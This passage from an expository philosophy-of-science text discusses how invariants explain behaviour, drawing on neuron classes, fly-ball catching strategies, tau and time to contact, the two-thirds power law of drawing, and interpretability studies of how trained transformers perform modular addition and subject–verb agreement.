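This reply doesn't distinguish class I neurons from class II neurons, which also combine fast excitation with slow recovery. The classes differ in how the resting state disappears, which depends on the balance between all the currents through the membrane. A mechanist could call this balance a form of organisation. Ross could accept that and still say that the balance corresponds to no particular set of parts, since different channels can produce it. She denies only that Kaplan and Craver have correctly described how the equation relates to real neurons.

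### Which questions each side answers best

Constraints work best for explaining why something never happens, as with Loyd's exchange of tiles. Accounts like Batterman's and Ross's work well for explaining a similarity between systems that differ internally. Kaplan and Craver say that finding the same pattern elsewhere does not help explain the original phenomenon. They are right if that phenomenon is the firing of one cell, but the neuroscientists Ross discusses set out to explain the similarity itself. People who seem to disagree about an explanation may be explaining different things, as with the three questions about the gas.

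Mechanists have the better answer when the question is about one system, especially about what would happen if someone changed it. A well-known model of crustacean nerve shows class I behaviour, but removing a single potassium current switches it to class II. The reduced equation can't predict this because it contains no potassium current. The equation applies before the change and fails afterwards, and only a model that includes the channels shows why. Similarly, renormalisation explains why water and xenon have the same exponent, but not why their critical temperatures are more than 350 degrees apart. That difference depends on the forces between their molecules.

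The shared explanations have this limitation because they are general. An explanation of why every member of a class behaves alike can cite only what is true of all of them, so it must leave out how the members differ. Frank's explanation of common patterns in biology is general and limited in the same way. A neuroscientist who learns that a cell shows class I behaviour, and who understands exactly why so many cells do, still has to examine its membrane to find out which channels it uses.

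## Whether the system uses the invariant: perception and movement

Every slide in the fifteen puzzle preserves the parity of p + d, but a player who has never heard of parity isn't using it to choose her moves. Psychologists have found quantities that stay the same, or change at a steady rate, while people catch balls, brake cars and draw. They have often concluded that people use these quantities to guide their movements. That conclusion combines three claims that need different evidence.

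An invariant is present if it appears in people's normal behaviour, which anyone can check by filming them. It is accessible if people can perceive differences in its value. To test this, a psychologist asks them to compare displays in which only that quantity reveals the correct answer. To find out whether people also rely on it, the psychologist has to change the quantity itself, as the investigator did with the counter in the sealed box.

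Zaal and Michaels (2003), in *The information for catching fly balls*, argue that only manipulating a cue can show that catchers use it. Earlier experiments had shown only that people can detect a certain cue and that they run as they would if they followed it. Wilson and Golonka (2013), in *Embodied Cognition is Not What you Think it is*, likewise distinguish the resources available to an organism from those it uses, and call the perturbation experiment the basic tool for finding out which ones it uses.

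### Running to catch a fly ball

In 1968 the physicist Seville Chapman worked out what a baseball fielder sees when a ball flies straight towards him. Suppose there is no air resistance, the ball's horizontal speed is u and it stays in the air for a time T. Its height at time t is ½gt(T − t). If the fielder is standing where the ball will land, the horizontal distance between them is u(T − t). Dividing the height by the distance gives the tangent of the ball's elevation angle α:

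tan α = gt/(2u).

The factor T − t cancels, so tan α rises at a constant rate. The same is true if he starts too far back and runs in at a steady speed w that gets him there just in time, except that u + w replaces u. The table shows what happens with a ball that travels 80 metres in 4 seconds if g is 10 metres per second squared.

| Fielder | tan α after 1 s | After 2 s | After 3 s |
|---|---|---|---|
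| Stands at 80 m | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Starts at 100 m and runs in at 5 m/s | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Stands at 100 m | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| Stands at 70 m | 0.30 | 0.67 | 1.50 |

A fielder sees a fly ball at an angle α above the horizontal. If tan α rises more and more slowly, the ball will land in front of him, and if it rises faster and faster, the ball will go over his head. Chapman proposed that fielders run so as to keep tan α rising at a constant rate, a strategy now called optical acceleration cancellation. A fielder who does this will reach the ball without knowing its speed or where it will land.

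McBeath, Shaffer and Kaiser (1995), in *How Baseball Outfielders Determine Where to Run to Catch Fly Balls*, doubted that fielders can use this cue, because people are poor at judging acceleration. McBeath and colleagues proposed that fielders instead run so that the ball appears to move in a straight line, since people are very good at seeing whether a line is curved. Let β be the horizontal angle the fielder sees between the ball and home plate, where the batter hit it. The ball's path looks straight if tan α/tan β stays constant.

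An ordinary catch usually shows both invariants. If tan α and tan β each rise at a constant rate, their ratio is constant too. In one experiment, a fielder ran with a video camera on his shoulder and caught 27 balls launched to either side of him from about 50 metres away. In the typical catch, a steady rise accounted for over 99% of the variation in tan α and 97% of the variation in tan β, and a straight path accounted for 96% of the variation in the ball's direction of movement across the image.

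McBeath and colleagues preferred the straight path partly because of how people ran. In another experiment, 71% of the running paths curved and only 3% had the constant speed they expected from Chapman's strategy. But keeping tan α increasing at a constant rate doesn't determine how a fielder should move sideways. The curved paths therefore count more against their version of Chapman's strategy, in which the fielder also stays level with the ball, than against acceleration cancellation itself. Each experiment also had only two fielders.

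The invariants can be present even when the fielder uses neither. In *Catching heuristics are optimal control policies*, Belousov, Neumann and colleagues (2016) calculated how a simulated fielder can best catch a ball when the fielder's information is uncertain. The simulation represents the ball and the fielder by their positions in space. In *Computational elements of natural vision*, Rothkopf and Hayhoe (2025) point out that the fielder's runs satisfy both Chapman's condition and McBeath's, although the fielder neither measures nor represents the angles.

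In *Catching fly balls in virtual reality*, Fink, Foo and Warren (2009) changed the ball's vertical motion in mid-flight to test the theories against each other. According to Brown University (2010), where they did the work, eight varsity baseball players and four softball players wore head-mounted displays and ran freely in a space 40 feet square. The researchers recorded the position of each player's head and glove as the ball followed a physically impossible path.

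If fielders keep the path straight, a sudden change in tan α should also affect how they run sideways, since they need to keep tan α in proportion to tan β. If they cancel acceleration, they need only run forwards or backwards until tan α is rising steadily again. If they worked out the landing point early in the flight, they would keep heading for it. The players' movements matched acceleration cancellation and conflicted with the other two theories. McBeath has since accepted part of this. Wang, McBeath and Sugar (2015) cite the experiment as evidence that fielders cancel optical acceleration.

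Some real balls provide a similar test. *Paradoxical pop-ups* (2008) describes very high balls that spin so fast that their paths have loops or sharp points near the top. After the top, the spin speeds up their horizontal motion, whereas air resistance keeps slowing a normal fly ball. The cues that usually guide fielders well appear to mislead them here, and even professionals run back and forth. These mistakes are better evidence of what fielders use than many successful catches, though a fielder who predicted a normal flight might make some of them too.

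The 2009 experiment has a gap of this kind, because a fielder might keep revising a prediction throughout the flight. Aguado and López-Moliner (2025), in *The predictive outfielder*, built a model that does so. A ball that leaves eye height with upward speed v takes 2v/g seconds to return. Its distance is its true size s divided by its angular size θ, and v is that distance multiplied by the rate at which α first rises. The flight time is therefore

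T = 2s(dα/dt)/(gθ).

Someone who knows s and g can estimate T from what she sees, work out where the ball will land, and keep updating both estimates as she runs. Aguado and López-Moliner say that Fink, Foo and Warren's experiment can barely distinguish this model from acceleration cancellation.

They therefore made virtual gravity 10% stronger or weaker and analysed how 11 people ran. When gravity was stronger, people moved away from the ball where acceleration cancellation predicted they would move towards it. A simulated fielder that cancelled acceleration couldn't reproduce these paths, even with extra adjustable parameters. The predictive model fitted best when it gave Earth's gravity a weight of about 19% and the virtual gravity the rest. With gravity 10% stronger, that mixture overestimates the remaining time by just under 2%.

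This is good evidence that people's running depends on gravity in a way that Chapman's strategy leaves out. But the ball always vanished for the last tenth of its flight, and participants never learned whether they had reached the right place. The researchers analysed the directions people took before the ball vanished, but people who know they will lose sight of a ball have a reason to predict where it will go. Fielders may also use different cues for different tasks. *When a Fly Ball Is Out of Reach* (Postma, Smith and colleagues, 2017) found that people did not use optical acceleration to judge whether a ball was catchable.

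### Tau and the time to contact

A fielder who has reached the right place still has to close her hand at the right moment. She might do so without knowing the ball's size, distance or speed. If a ball of size s is at distance D and approaches her eye at a constant speed v, its angular size is θ ≈ s/D, which grows at the rate sv/D². The ratio of the two is called tau:

τ = θ/(dθ/dt) = D/v.

The ball's distance divided by its speed, D/v, is the time left before it arrives. A 7-centimetre ball that is 10 metres away and moving at 20 metres per second has an angular size of 0.007 radians, which grows by 0.014 radians per second. Tau, the angular size divided by its rate of growth, is half a second. It would still be half a second if the ball were twice as wide, or twice as far away and twice as fast.

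The psychologist David Lee proposed in 1976 that people use tau to time their actions. *The History and Philosophy of Ecological Psychology* recounts his first example, a driver deciding how hard to brake when the car in front brakes suddenly. If the obstacle is stationary at distance D, and the driver is moving at speed v and slowing down at a rate a, tau changes at the rate −1 + aD/v². The car will stop in time if a is at least v²/(2D), which means that tau falls by no more than half a second per second. So the driver could brake correctly by watching how tau changes.

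There is good evidence that people have access to tau. *Gravity and Known Size Calibrate Visual Information to Time Parabolic Trajectories* reports an experiment by David Regan and Stanley Hamstra in which people could detect differences in tau of about 7% to 13%, even though they could not work out the answer from either the size of the image or its rate of growth. Other researchers have found neurons in pigeons that respond when an object is a certain time away, whatever its size and speed.

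In 1991, Geert Savelsbergh and his colleagues tested whether people rely on tau by asking them to catch a glowing ball in the dark. On some trials the ball deflated from 7.5 to 5.5 centimetres across as it approached. Shrinking slows the growth of the image, so tau is longer than the time left before the ball arrives. If a ball is shrinking by 20% per second, someone who starts to close her hand when tau reaches half a second will start about 45 milliseconds late. The catchers did close their hands later on the deflating ball. But the psychologist John Wann argued in 1996 that the delay was much smaller than if they had used tau alone. A deflating ball's image is also smaller and grows more slowly, so someone who relied on the image's size or rate of growth would be late too.

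James Tresilian, another psychologist, made a broader case against tau in the 1990s. Tau ignores acceleration, gives the time until the ball reaches the eye rather than the hand, and can be wrong if the object isn't round and rotates. For example, a ball dropped from 5 metres above someone's head takes about a second to reach them. After half a second it is 3.75 metres away and moving at 5 metres per second, so tau is 0.75 seconds, but because the ball is accelerating, it will arrive in 0.5. Tresilian concluded that people combine several sources of information, and that the mixture depends on the task.

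*Intercepting accelerated moving targets* notes that people are poor at perceiving changes in speed, which lends some support to the idea that they ignore acceleration when timing a catch. McBeath and colleagues used the same weakness to argue against Chapman's account. The weakness is evidence about what people can perceive, so it can make a strategy more or less plausible, but it doesn't show which strategy they use.

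Later work mostly supports Tresilian. *Ball-Flight Viewing Duration and Estimates of Passing Height in Baseball* lists tau as one of several possible cues, along with estimated distance divided by estimated speed and the ball's position relative to other objects. Aguado and López-Moliner asked people to press a button when a ball they could no longer see returned to eye level. They pressed too early for balls larger than normal and too late for smaller ones. The effect was small, but people using tau alone would not have shown it, because tau doesn't depend on size.

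### The power law of drawing

When people draw an ellipse quickly, their hands slow down around the tight bends and speed up along the flatter sides. In 1983 Francesco Lacquaniti, Carlo Terzuolo and Paolo Viviani found that the angular speed of the hand varies as the curvature κ to the power 2/3. The speed along the path is the angular speed divided by κ, so it varies as

v = Kκ^(−1/3),

where K stays constant during the movement. If one part of the ellipse is eight times as sharply curved as another, the hand moves half as fast there. *Biological kinematics* reviews similar findings for feet, eyes, tongues and the paths people walk.

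One can easily read this regularity as a rule the brain follows. *The speed-curvature power law in tongue movements of repetitive speech*, for instance, says that the motor system exploits invariances to reduce the number of ways it could move, and gives this law as an example. Perception also seems to fit the law. According to *Motor Control Adherence to the Two-thirds Power Law Differs in Autistic Development*, a movement that obeys the law seems to have a constant speed, although its speed varies.

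The strongest support for planning in the brain comes from Andrew Schwartz's recordings of monkeys in the 1990s. He combined the activity of many cells in the motor cortex into a single arrow representing the hand's direction and speed, and the arrow followed the power law while the monkeys drew. But recordings of normal drawing can't show whether the cortex imposes the law or reflects movements that follow it for another reason. Researchers face a similar problem when they can decode information from a neural network but don't know whether the network uses it.

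A second explanation is that people move as smoothly as possible. Viviani and Tamar Flash showed in 1995 that the law approximately follows if the hand minimises jerk, which is the rate at which acceleration changes. In 2015 Dongsung Huh and Terrence Sejnowski calculated that the smoothest movements around other shapes should have different exponents, and people's movements had the predicted exponents when they drew those shapes. This counts against a fixed rule with an exponent of −1/3, although it doesn't show that the brain calculates jerk.

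The mechanics of the limb may be enough by themselves. Suppose that the hand swings sideways as x = A cos ωt and up and down as y = B sin ωt, as two springs could make it do. The curvature of the resulting ellipse is κ = ABω³/v³, so

v = (AB)^(1/3) ω κ^(−1/3).

The law holds exactly, without any rule relating speed to curvature. In 1996 Paul Gribble and David Ostry simulated an arm with springy, damped muscles and found that its movements followed the law even when the commands sent to it did not.

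*Hierarchical Control of Visually-Guided Movements in a 3D-Printed Robot Arm* shows this more directly, using a robot arm made to follow a point that moved around an ellipse at constant speed. When the point moved slowly, the arm matched its speed. When the point went around about 0.8 times a second, the arm couldn't keep up, and its speed followed the power law with an exponent of about −1/3 (the fit was good but not perfect, with an r² of 0.78). Moving around an ellipse at constant speed requires quick adjustments on top of the two basic swings in the equations above. A sluggish arm loses more of these adjustments, so its movement is closer to the two swings alone.

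*The speed–curvature power law in Drosophila larval locomotion* found the law in crawling fly larvae, whose nervous systems are much simpler than ours. The robot and larva results don't explain what produces the law in human drawing, but they show that the law doesn't require a motor cortex.

A fourth explanation is noise in the commands to muscles. Christopher Harris and Daniel Wolpert proposed in 1998 that stronger commands are less precise, so a person who wants to stay accurate has to slow down where a bend would require large forces. In *Reinforcement learning control of a biomechanical model of the upper extremity*, a simulated arm learned by trial and error to reach targets quickly despite such noise, and its movements followed the power law although nobody had built the law in.

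All four explanations are compatible with the law for ordinary ellipses, and some could be true together, since a brain that reduces the effects of noise will tend to produce smooth movements. The law's exceptions are more useful for distinguishing the explanations. Stefan Schaal and Dagmar Sternad found that the exponent deviated by 30–40% when people traced large ellipses, and argued that the law therefore can't be part of how the brain plans movements. If the joints swing regularly, a small movement of the hand is nearly a pure ellipse, but the geometry of the arm distorts a large one. We should therefore expect the law to fail for larger drawings if it comes from the joints, whereas a planning rule wouldn't by itself explain the failure.

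### Testing for a controlled variable

The engineer William Powers, who developed perceptual control theory in the 1960s and 1970s, proposed a general test of whether someone is keeping a quantity steady. *Control blindness* uses the example of a person in a shower to explain his theory. She compares how warm the water feels with how warm she wants it and turns the tap if the two differ, which changes how warm the water feels.

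The simplest version of this loop shows what to measure. Let q be the water temperature, r the temperature she wants and d everything else that affects the temperature. If her adjustment is G times the remaining error, then q = G(r − q) + d, and so

q = (Gr + d)/(1 + G).

Suppose the boiler falters and the water would cool by 10 degrees if she did nothing. If G is 19, the water cools by only half a degree. An observer who saw only the steady temperature couldn't tell whether she was controlling it or nothing had disturbed it. *Living Control Systems* therefore says that researchers can identify a controlled variable only by disturbing it.

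In the procedure *To Mix or Not To Mix?* describes, the experimenter guesses which variable a person is controlling, disturbs it and watches whether the person removes the effect. If the person doesn't, the experimenter rejects the guess and tries another. *Why Do We Need Computational Models of Psychological Change and Recovery* points out that the person must also be able to sense the variable and act on it. Otherwise, the test will fail for the wrong reason.

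A system can restore a variable without sensing it. A marble returns to the bottom of a bowl after a push, but nothing senses its position. Wilson and Golonka describe small robots that turn away from obstacles at their sides but can't detect a block directly in front of them. A robot pushes such a block along until it turns to avoid something else, so scattered blocks end up in heaps. If someone scattered the blocks again, the robots would heap them up again, although no part of any robot detects a heap. The experimenter should therefore also prevent the system from sensing the variable it supposedly uses and check that the correction stops.

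McLeod, Reed and colleagues (2008), in *How soccer players head the ball*, tested footballers in virtual reality by switching the ball in mid-flight from a nearly parabolic path to a straight one, which made its elevation angle suddenly rise faster or more slowly. About one reaction time later, the players changed their running speed and brought the rate of rise back towards its earlier value. This is stronger evidence that players use the rate than a steady rate during normal play would be, because they opposed a change that would otherwise have persisted.

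A successful test still doesn't show how the system controls the variable. A person turning the tap, a valve containing wax that expands with heat and an electronic thermostat can all keep a shower at the same temperature. A device that measured the incoming cold water and added the right amount of heat could do so without sensing the shower's temperature, much as a feedforward circuit can give a cell perfect adaptation. Blocking the sensor in the shower would distinguish that device, which would keep working, but it wouldn't distinguish the wax valve from the thermostat.

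The footballers could also judge the elevation angle in several ways. If a player follows the ball with her eyes, its image hardly moves on her retina, so she might rely on signals about how far her eyes and head have turned, or on the apparent movement of the background. An experimenter could separate these by repeating the test against a blank virtual sky. If the players still corrected their speed, they would not need the background, though they might still use it when it was visible.

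## Trained networks that compute the same function in different ways

Researchers can read or change every number in a trained neural network, whereas they can't record every nerve cell in a running footballer. The network's weights are the numbers set by training, and they stay fixed afterwards. For each input, the network uses them to calculate intermediate numbers, called activations, and then a raw score, called a logit, for each possible answer. Its answer is the one with the highest logit. Training usually starts from random weights, so two networks can end up giving the same answers with very different weights.

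Modular addition is a useful test case because we know the function completely. As the modulo 5 box shows, knowing the function isn't enough to identify the algorithm. The algorithms in that box were hypothetical, but researchers can train many networks and see which algorithms the networks learn.

### Two ways to add on a circle

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small transformers (the kind of network behind most language models) to add modulo 59. A transformer represents each input by a list of numbers called an embedding. In many of the trained networks, the embeddings placed the numbers 0 to 58 around one or more circles, with the number a at the point

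(cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πk/59.

The whole number k differs from circle to circle. When k is 1, the numbers run in their usual order, as on a clock. When k is 17, adding 1 moves a point 17 places around the circle.

One algorithm, which Neel Nanda and colleagues had found earlier, adds the two angles. It multiplies coordinates according to the school formulas

cos w(a + b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb,
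sin w(a + b) = sin wa cos wb + cos wa sin wb.

It then compares the resulting point with the point for each possible answer c, by multiplying matching coordinates and adding the products. The logit for c is therefore

cos w(a + b) cos wc + sin w(a + b) sin wc = cos(w(a + b − c)),

which is highest when c is the correct answer. Zhong and colleagues call this the Clock.

The Clock has to multiply numbers that come from different inputs. Transformers can do this with attention, which scales the information from one input by an amount calculated from another. When Zhong and colleagues fixed the attention so that it treated every input alike, the network used a different algorithm, the Pizza. It begins by averaging the two points:

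½(cos wa + cos wb, sin wa + sin wb) = cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

This average lies at half the required angle, or directly opposite if the first factor is negative. The network can double the angle and remove the sign by using absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is never more than about 0.17 away from cos 2t. Subtracting the size of the second coordinate from the size of the first gives approximately |cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos w(a + b). The same operation with the axes turned by 45° gives the matching sine. Comparing the result with each c produces the logit

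|cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c)).

The extra factor depends on how far apart a and b are on the circle. Two points on opposite sides average to the centre, which has no direction, so the network gets almost no information from them.

The numbers are easy to check modulo 5, with k = 1 and w = 72°. Three different pairs that add up to 3 give these logits:

| Algorithm and inputs | c = 0 | c = 1 | c = 2 | c = 3 | c = 4 |
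|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock, any of the pairs | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.31 |
| Pizza, 4 and 4 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.31 |
| Pizza, 1 and 2 | −0.65 | −0.65 | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| Pizza, 0 and 3 | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.10 |

Both algorithms answer 3 every time, and their answers share every invariance of the sum, but the Pizza's logits do not. Lowering one input by 1 and raising the other by 1 leaves the Clock's logits unchanged, but in the Pizza, going from 1 and 2 to 0 and 3 cuts the correct answer's lead over the nearest wrong answer from 0.56 to 0.21. Swapping the inputs changes neither algorithm's logits, so an investigator would have to choose the right transformation to tell the two apart.

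### Measuring the difference

Zhong and colleagues measure this difference with a quantity called distance irrelevance. They take the logit of the correct answer for every pair of inputs and find how much it varies among pairs with the same a − b. They average this variation over all values of a − b and divide by the variation among all pairs. An ideal Pizza scores 0, because a − b determines its correct logit. An ideal Clock has no score, because its correct logit never varies, but real networks are noisy enough to have one. The network with fixed attention scored 0.17 and an ordinary transformer scored 0.85.

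The other measure, gradient symmetricity, compares the directions in which moving each input's embedding raises a given logit fastest. In the Pizza, only the average of the two points matters, so the directions are the same and the score is 1. In the Clock, the directions differ by an angle of w(a − b), and the score averages 0 over all pairs. The network with fixed attention scored 0.99. The ordinary transformer scored 0.33, which rules out a pure Pizza but is also well above the ideal Clock's score of 0.

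A good fit to one formula is weak evidence for it unless someone also tests the other. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one of the circles in the fixed-attention network, the Clock formula accounted for about 75% of the variation in the network's logits, while the Pizza formula accounted for 99%. The two formulas have a correlation of about 0.9 over all inputs and answers, so either one will fit logits produced by the other fairly well.

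The networks also gave different answers when circles were removed. With one circle left, the fixed-attention network was right 32.8% of the time, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular values of a − b. With three circles, its accuracy reached 91.4%, because points opposite each other on one circle need not be opposite on another. The ordinary transformer was always right with three circles.

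Not all networks are clearly Clocks or Pizzas. When Zhong and colleagues gradually restored the attention, they found a fairly sharp change from Pizza to Clock, though some networks near the boundary may combine the two. More importantly, only about 34% of their one-layer transformers had circular embeddings. In others, the numbers lay along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues did not explain most of these networks.

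### Networks that combine permutations

Modular addition is an example of a group, a set of operations in which doing one after another always has the same effect as a single operation in the set, and every operation can be undone by one in the set. The ways of reordering five cards also form a group. Researchers can train a network to take two reorderings and output the single reordering that has the same effect as doing both in turn.

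In 2023 Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda proposed that networks solve all such tasks in the same way, by representing each operation as a matrix and multiplying the matrices. The Clock is then the special case in which the matrices are rotations. Dashiell Stander and colleagues later examined networks trained on reorderings and reported that these networks used cosets instead. One coset, for example, contains all the reorderings that move the first card to third place. A network that works out several cosets containing a reordering can identify the reordering by elimination.

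In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) say that Stander's group used identical conditions and refuted the claim of universality. They are not neutral, since their own theory builds on cosets. Any function on a finite group, including one that depends only on where the first card goes, is a sum of entries from matrices of the kind Chughtai and colleagues described. Finding such entries in a network's activations therefore doesn't show that the network multiplies matrices. To settle the question, researchers would need to find the product of two matrices at an intermediate step and show that the network's answer depends on it.

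### One template for Clocks and Pizzas

McCracken and colleagues argue that the disagreement about modular addition is superficial, because Clocks, Pizzas and simpler networks without attention all carry out the same abstract algorithm, an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem.

In the exact version, someone who knows that a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 can work out that the number is 10. Each remainder narrows the candidates to a coset, and only one number below 91 is in both cosets. This can't work modulo 59, because 59 is prime and doesn't split into smaller factors the way 91 splits into 7 and 13.

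Circles provide a substitute. When k is 17, adding 7 moves a point one place round the circle, because 7 × 17 = 119 = 2 × 59 + 1. The numbers c − 14, c − 7, c, c + 7 and c + 14 are so neighbours on that circle, and McCracken and colleagues call such a run an approximate coset. They model each first-layer neuron as a wave with a single value of k, and prove that such a neuron is active only when the answer lies in one of these runs. Different values of k give different runs, so a few values together identify the answer.

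They also prove how many values of k are enough. Suppose the logit for c is the sum of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/n) over m randomly chosen values of k. With probability at least ρ, the correct logit beats every other by more than a fraction δ of its own size if

m > [2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)] / [ln(π/δ) − 1].

Five values are enough for n = 59, a 90% probability and a lead of one tenth. Multiplying n by 100 raises the number only to nine. In the trained networks, the number of values did grow roughly with the logarithm of n for Clocks, Pizzas and networks without attention.

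McCracken and colleagues may have found only a description vague enough to fit everything. They compare an abstract algorithm to a graph search method that programmers can implement with different data structures. Their abstract algorithm fails the earlier test for coarse descriptions, because they designed it to reconcile algorithms that others had already described.

But it has something that "responds only to the sum" lacked. It says what individual neurons do, so it excludes networks that store every answer separately or count upwards one step at a time. It also led to a prediction about the number of frequencies that could have been wrong. The claim that each neuron has mainly one frequency is informative too, because any pattern at all over 59 numbers is a sum of waves with many frequencies. (The non-circular networks are not automatically counterexamples, as the claim concerns neurons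 and not embeddings.)

It seems best to count the template as a discovery about mechanism that leaves out the step where the Clock and the Pizza differ. That step can be ignored when explaining why networks need so few frequencies, but not when explaining why a damaged network fails on particular pairs of inputs. In *Position*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) make the general point that when researchers compare networks trained from different random starting points, they treat whatever is specific to one network as noise.

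### Algorithmic cores

Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, recommends looking for what trained networks share and not for the circuits of any one of them. His method finds a small set of directions in a network's activations, which he calls an algorithmic core, in four steps:

1. Run the network on many inputs and record the activations at one layer in a table H, with a row for each input and the average subtracted.
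2. For each input, calculate how much each relevant output would change if each activation changed slightly. Collect these sensitivities in a second table, J.
3. Break the product HJᵀ into separate patterns, written UΣVᵀ, and rank them by strength.
4. Keep the r strongest patterns and convert them back into directions in the activations, which are the directions spanned by HᵀUᵣ.

The core excludes activations that vary a great deal but have no effect on the output, as well as those that would affect the output but never vary. Schiffman then tests the core. It is sufficient if the network still performs well when he keeps only the core, and necessary if performance falls to about chance when he removes it.

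He first trained three transformers on sequences from a chain of four states arranged in a ring. At each step the chain stays where it is with probability 0.75 and otherwise moves to the next state, so the best possible prediction is right 75% of the time. Each network had 64 activations at the layer he studied, and each core had three dimensions. With only the core, accuracy stayed at 74.8%. Without it, accuracy fell to between 24% and 26%, about what random guessing would give.

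Schiffman measured how far the three cores pointed in the same directions, on a scale from 0 to 1, and got overlaps of 0.02 to 0.04. But after the best linear change of coordinates, the activity in any two cores was almost identical. Each pair of networks had two correlations of 0.999 and a third between 0.93 and 0.96. The average is about 0.98, which he describes as near 0.99.

Two three-dimensional subspaces chosen at random from 64 dimensions have an expected overlap of 3/64, or about 0.05, so the low overlap is not very surprising. Renumbering a network's activations and adjusting the weights to match would also change the directions of its core without changing how the network works. The low overlap therefore doesn't show that the networks have different mechanisms.

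The high correlations should also be interpreted with caution. In Schiffman's controls, randomly chosen subspaces reach 0.89 and 0.65 on the first two correlations because all the networks receive the same inputs. Only the third correlation clearly separates the cores (0.95) from random subspaces (0.16) and untrained networks (0.45).

Even the third follows if each core records only the current state. Such a core contains four points, one for each state. If the four points don't lie in one plane, a linear change of coordinates and a shift will map any such set onto any other, so the correlations will be perfect.

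Schiffman also fitted a linear operator A that predicts the core's next position from its present one, zₜ₊₁ ≈ Azₜ. The operator's eigenvalues (the factors by which it stretches or rotates particular directions) closely matched the chain's own values of 0.75 ± 0.25i and 0.5. He takes this to suggest that the cores encode the chain's dynamics. The match is good evidence that the core contains a clean record of the current state, since random subspaces failed this test. It isn't evidence that the network represents the transition probabilities, because the data move between the four points with those probabilities whatever the network does with them. Applying the same calculation to the raw input symbols would give the same eigenvalues.

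### Rotations modulo 53

Schiffman's next three transformers added numbers modulo 53. They answered the training examples correctly early on but stayed near chance on new ones until about the 800th pass through the data, when their accuracy on the new examples jumped. Researchers call this pattern grokking. Small cores that were both necessary and sufficient appeared at the same time as the jump.

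To find out what the cores did, Schiffman averaged each core's activity over all test inputs with the same answer c, which gave 53 average points, r_0 to r_52. He then fitted an operator A that takes each average to the next, r_{c+1} ≈ A r_c. The eigenvalues of A were scattered inside the unit circle before grokking and moved onto it at grokking. Schiffman concludes that the networks had learned a rotational mechanism. The rotations differed between runs, just as Zhong's circles could have different values of k.

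Most of that result comes from the task. Adding 1 fifty-three times modulo 53 brings you back to the start, so an operator that takes every average exactly to the next must satisfy A⁵³ = I on the space the averages span. If v is an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, then

v = A⁵³v = λ⁵³v,

so λ⁵³ = 1 and λ has size 1. Every operator with period 53 has all its eigenvalues on the circle, at multiples of about 6.8°. The location of the eigenvalues therefore adds nothing once we know that the fit is exact.

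A better question is whether such an operator exists at all, and the answer depends on the number of dimensions. With the overall average subtracted, 53 points can span up to 52 dimensions. If they do, an exact operator always exists, even for randomly placed points. In ten dimensions, random points would almost never have one. By the 2,000th pass, Schiffman's networks needed only about ten dimensions to perform normally. He also fitted the operator on some answers and tested it on others, a test that random points would fail. The important finding is that a small part of the network arranges the answers so that adding 1 has the same linear effect everywhere.

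The same reasoning weakens one of his later results. As training continued with weight decay, a penalty that shrinks the weights, the cores grew from about 15 dimensions to 50, and the operator came close to containing all 26 possible rotations. But 53 points placed at random in 52 dimensions would also give all 26. His better evidence for growing redundancy is that he had to remove more and more dimensions to reduce accuracy to chance, although the number needed for good performance stayed about the same.

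The operator also doesn't distinguish a Clock from a Pizza, because averaging over inputs with the same answer removes the factor that differs between them. In the modulo 5 example, the five ordered pairs that add up to 3 have factors of 1, 0.81, 0.81, 0.31 and 0.31, which average about 0.65. Every other answer has the same average. After averaging, a Pizza is therefore a smaller Clock, and both rotate in the same way when the answer increases by 1. Schiffman's method finds an invariant that the two algorithms share, as he intended, but it doesn't show how a network gets from a and b to the answer.

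### A shared axis in six language models

His evidence from language models depends less on the structure of the task. He studied how LLaMA-3.1, Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and three sizes of GPT-2 choose between singular and plural verbs. The largest of these six models has about 260 times as many weights as the smallest. The prompts contained a distracting noun, as in "The key to the cabinets", and he scored each model by how strongly it favored "are" and "were" over "is" and "was".

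In every model, the core was a single axis in one of the later layers. The table gives the probability that a plural prompt received a higher plural score than a singular prompt did, so 0.5 is chance and 0 means consistently wrong.

| Change to the activations | Range across the six models |
|---|---|
| None | 0.81–0.93 |
| Keep only the axis | 0.92–1.00 |
| Remove the axis | 0.10–0.24 |
| Reverse the position along the axis | 0.02–0.09 |

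For "The key next to the cabinets", reversing the axis in one model lowered the probability of "is" from 0.51 to 0.01 and raised the probability of "are" from 0.06 to 0.75. When Schiffman reversed the axis while the models were generating text freely, they also made mistakes with verbs he hadn't used to find the axis, such as "has" and "have".

These experiments are evidence that the models rely on the axis, which correlations alone could not provide. The positions of prompts along the axis also correlated between models from different families, at 0.62 to 0.94. Any two models that separate singular from plural will show some correlation, but the correlation stayed positive after Schiffman removed the effect of whether each of the two nouns was singular or plural.

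The analysis found only one dimension partly because it used a single score. In GPT-2 Large, the axis came from the final state, where the score is a fixed weighted sum of the activations, so the core could not have had more than one dimension. The other five models didn't have this restriction, but their second directions were still at least 40 times weaker than their first.

Removing the axis pushed the models' performance well below chance, and keeping only the axis improved it. Both results make sense if the rest of the activations still carry the grammatical number of the distracting noun. So the axis seems to hold the result of identifying the subject, and six models could share it even if they identify the subject in different ways. A harder task, identifying who received a drink in a sentence with two names, needed cores at two places in the network and 16 to 143 dimensions in total.

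### A network that predicts orbits

Newton inferred a force law from the shapes and periods of orbits. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that predicts orbits has done anything similar. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights on ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted positions in new ones with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit.

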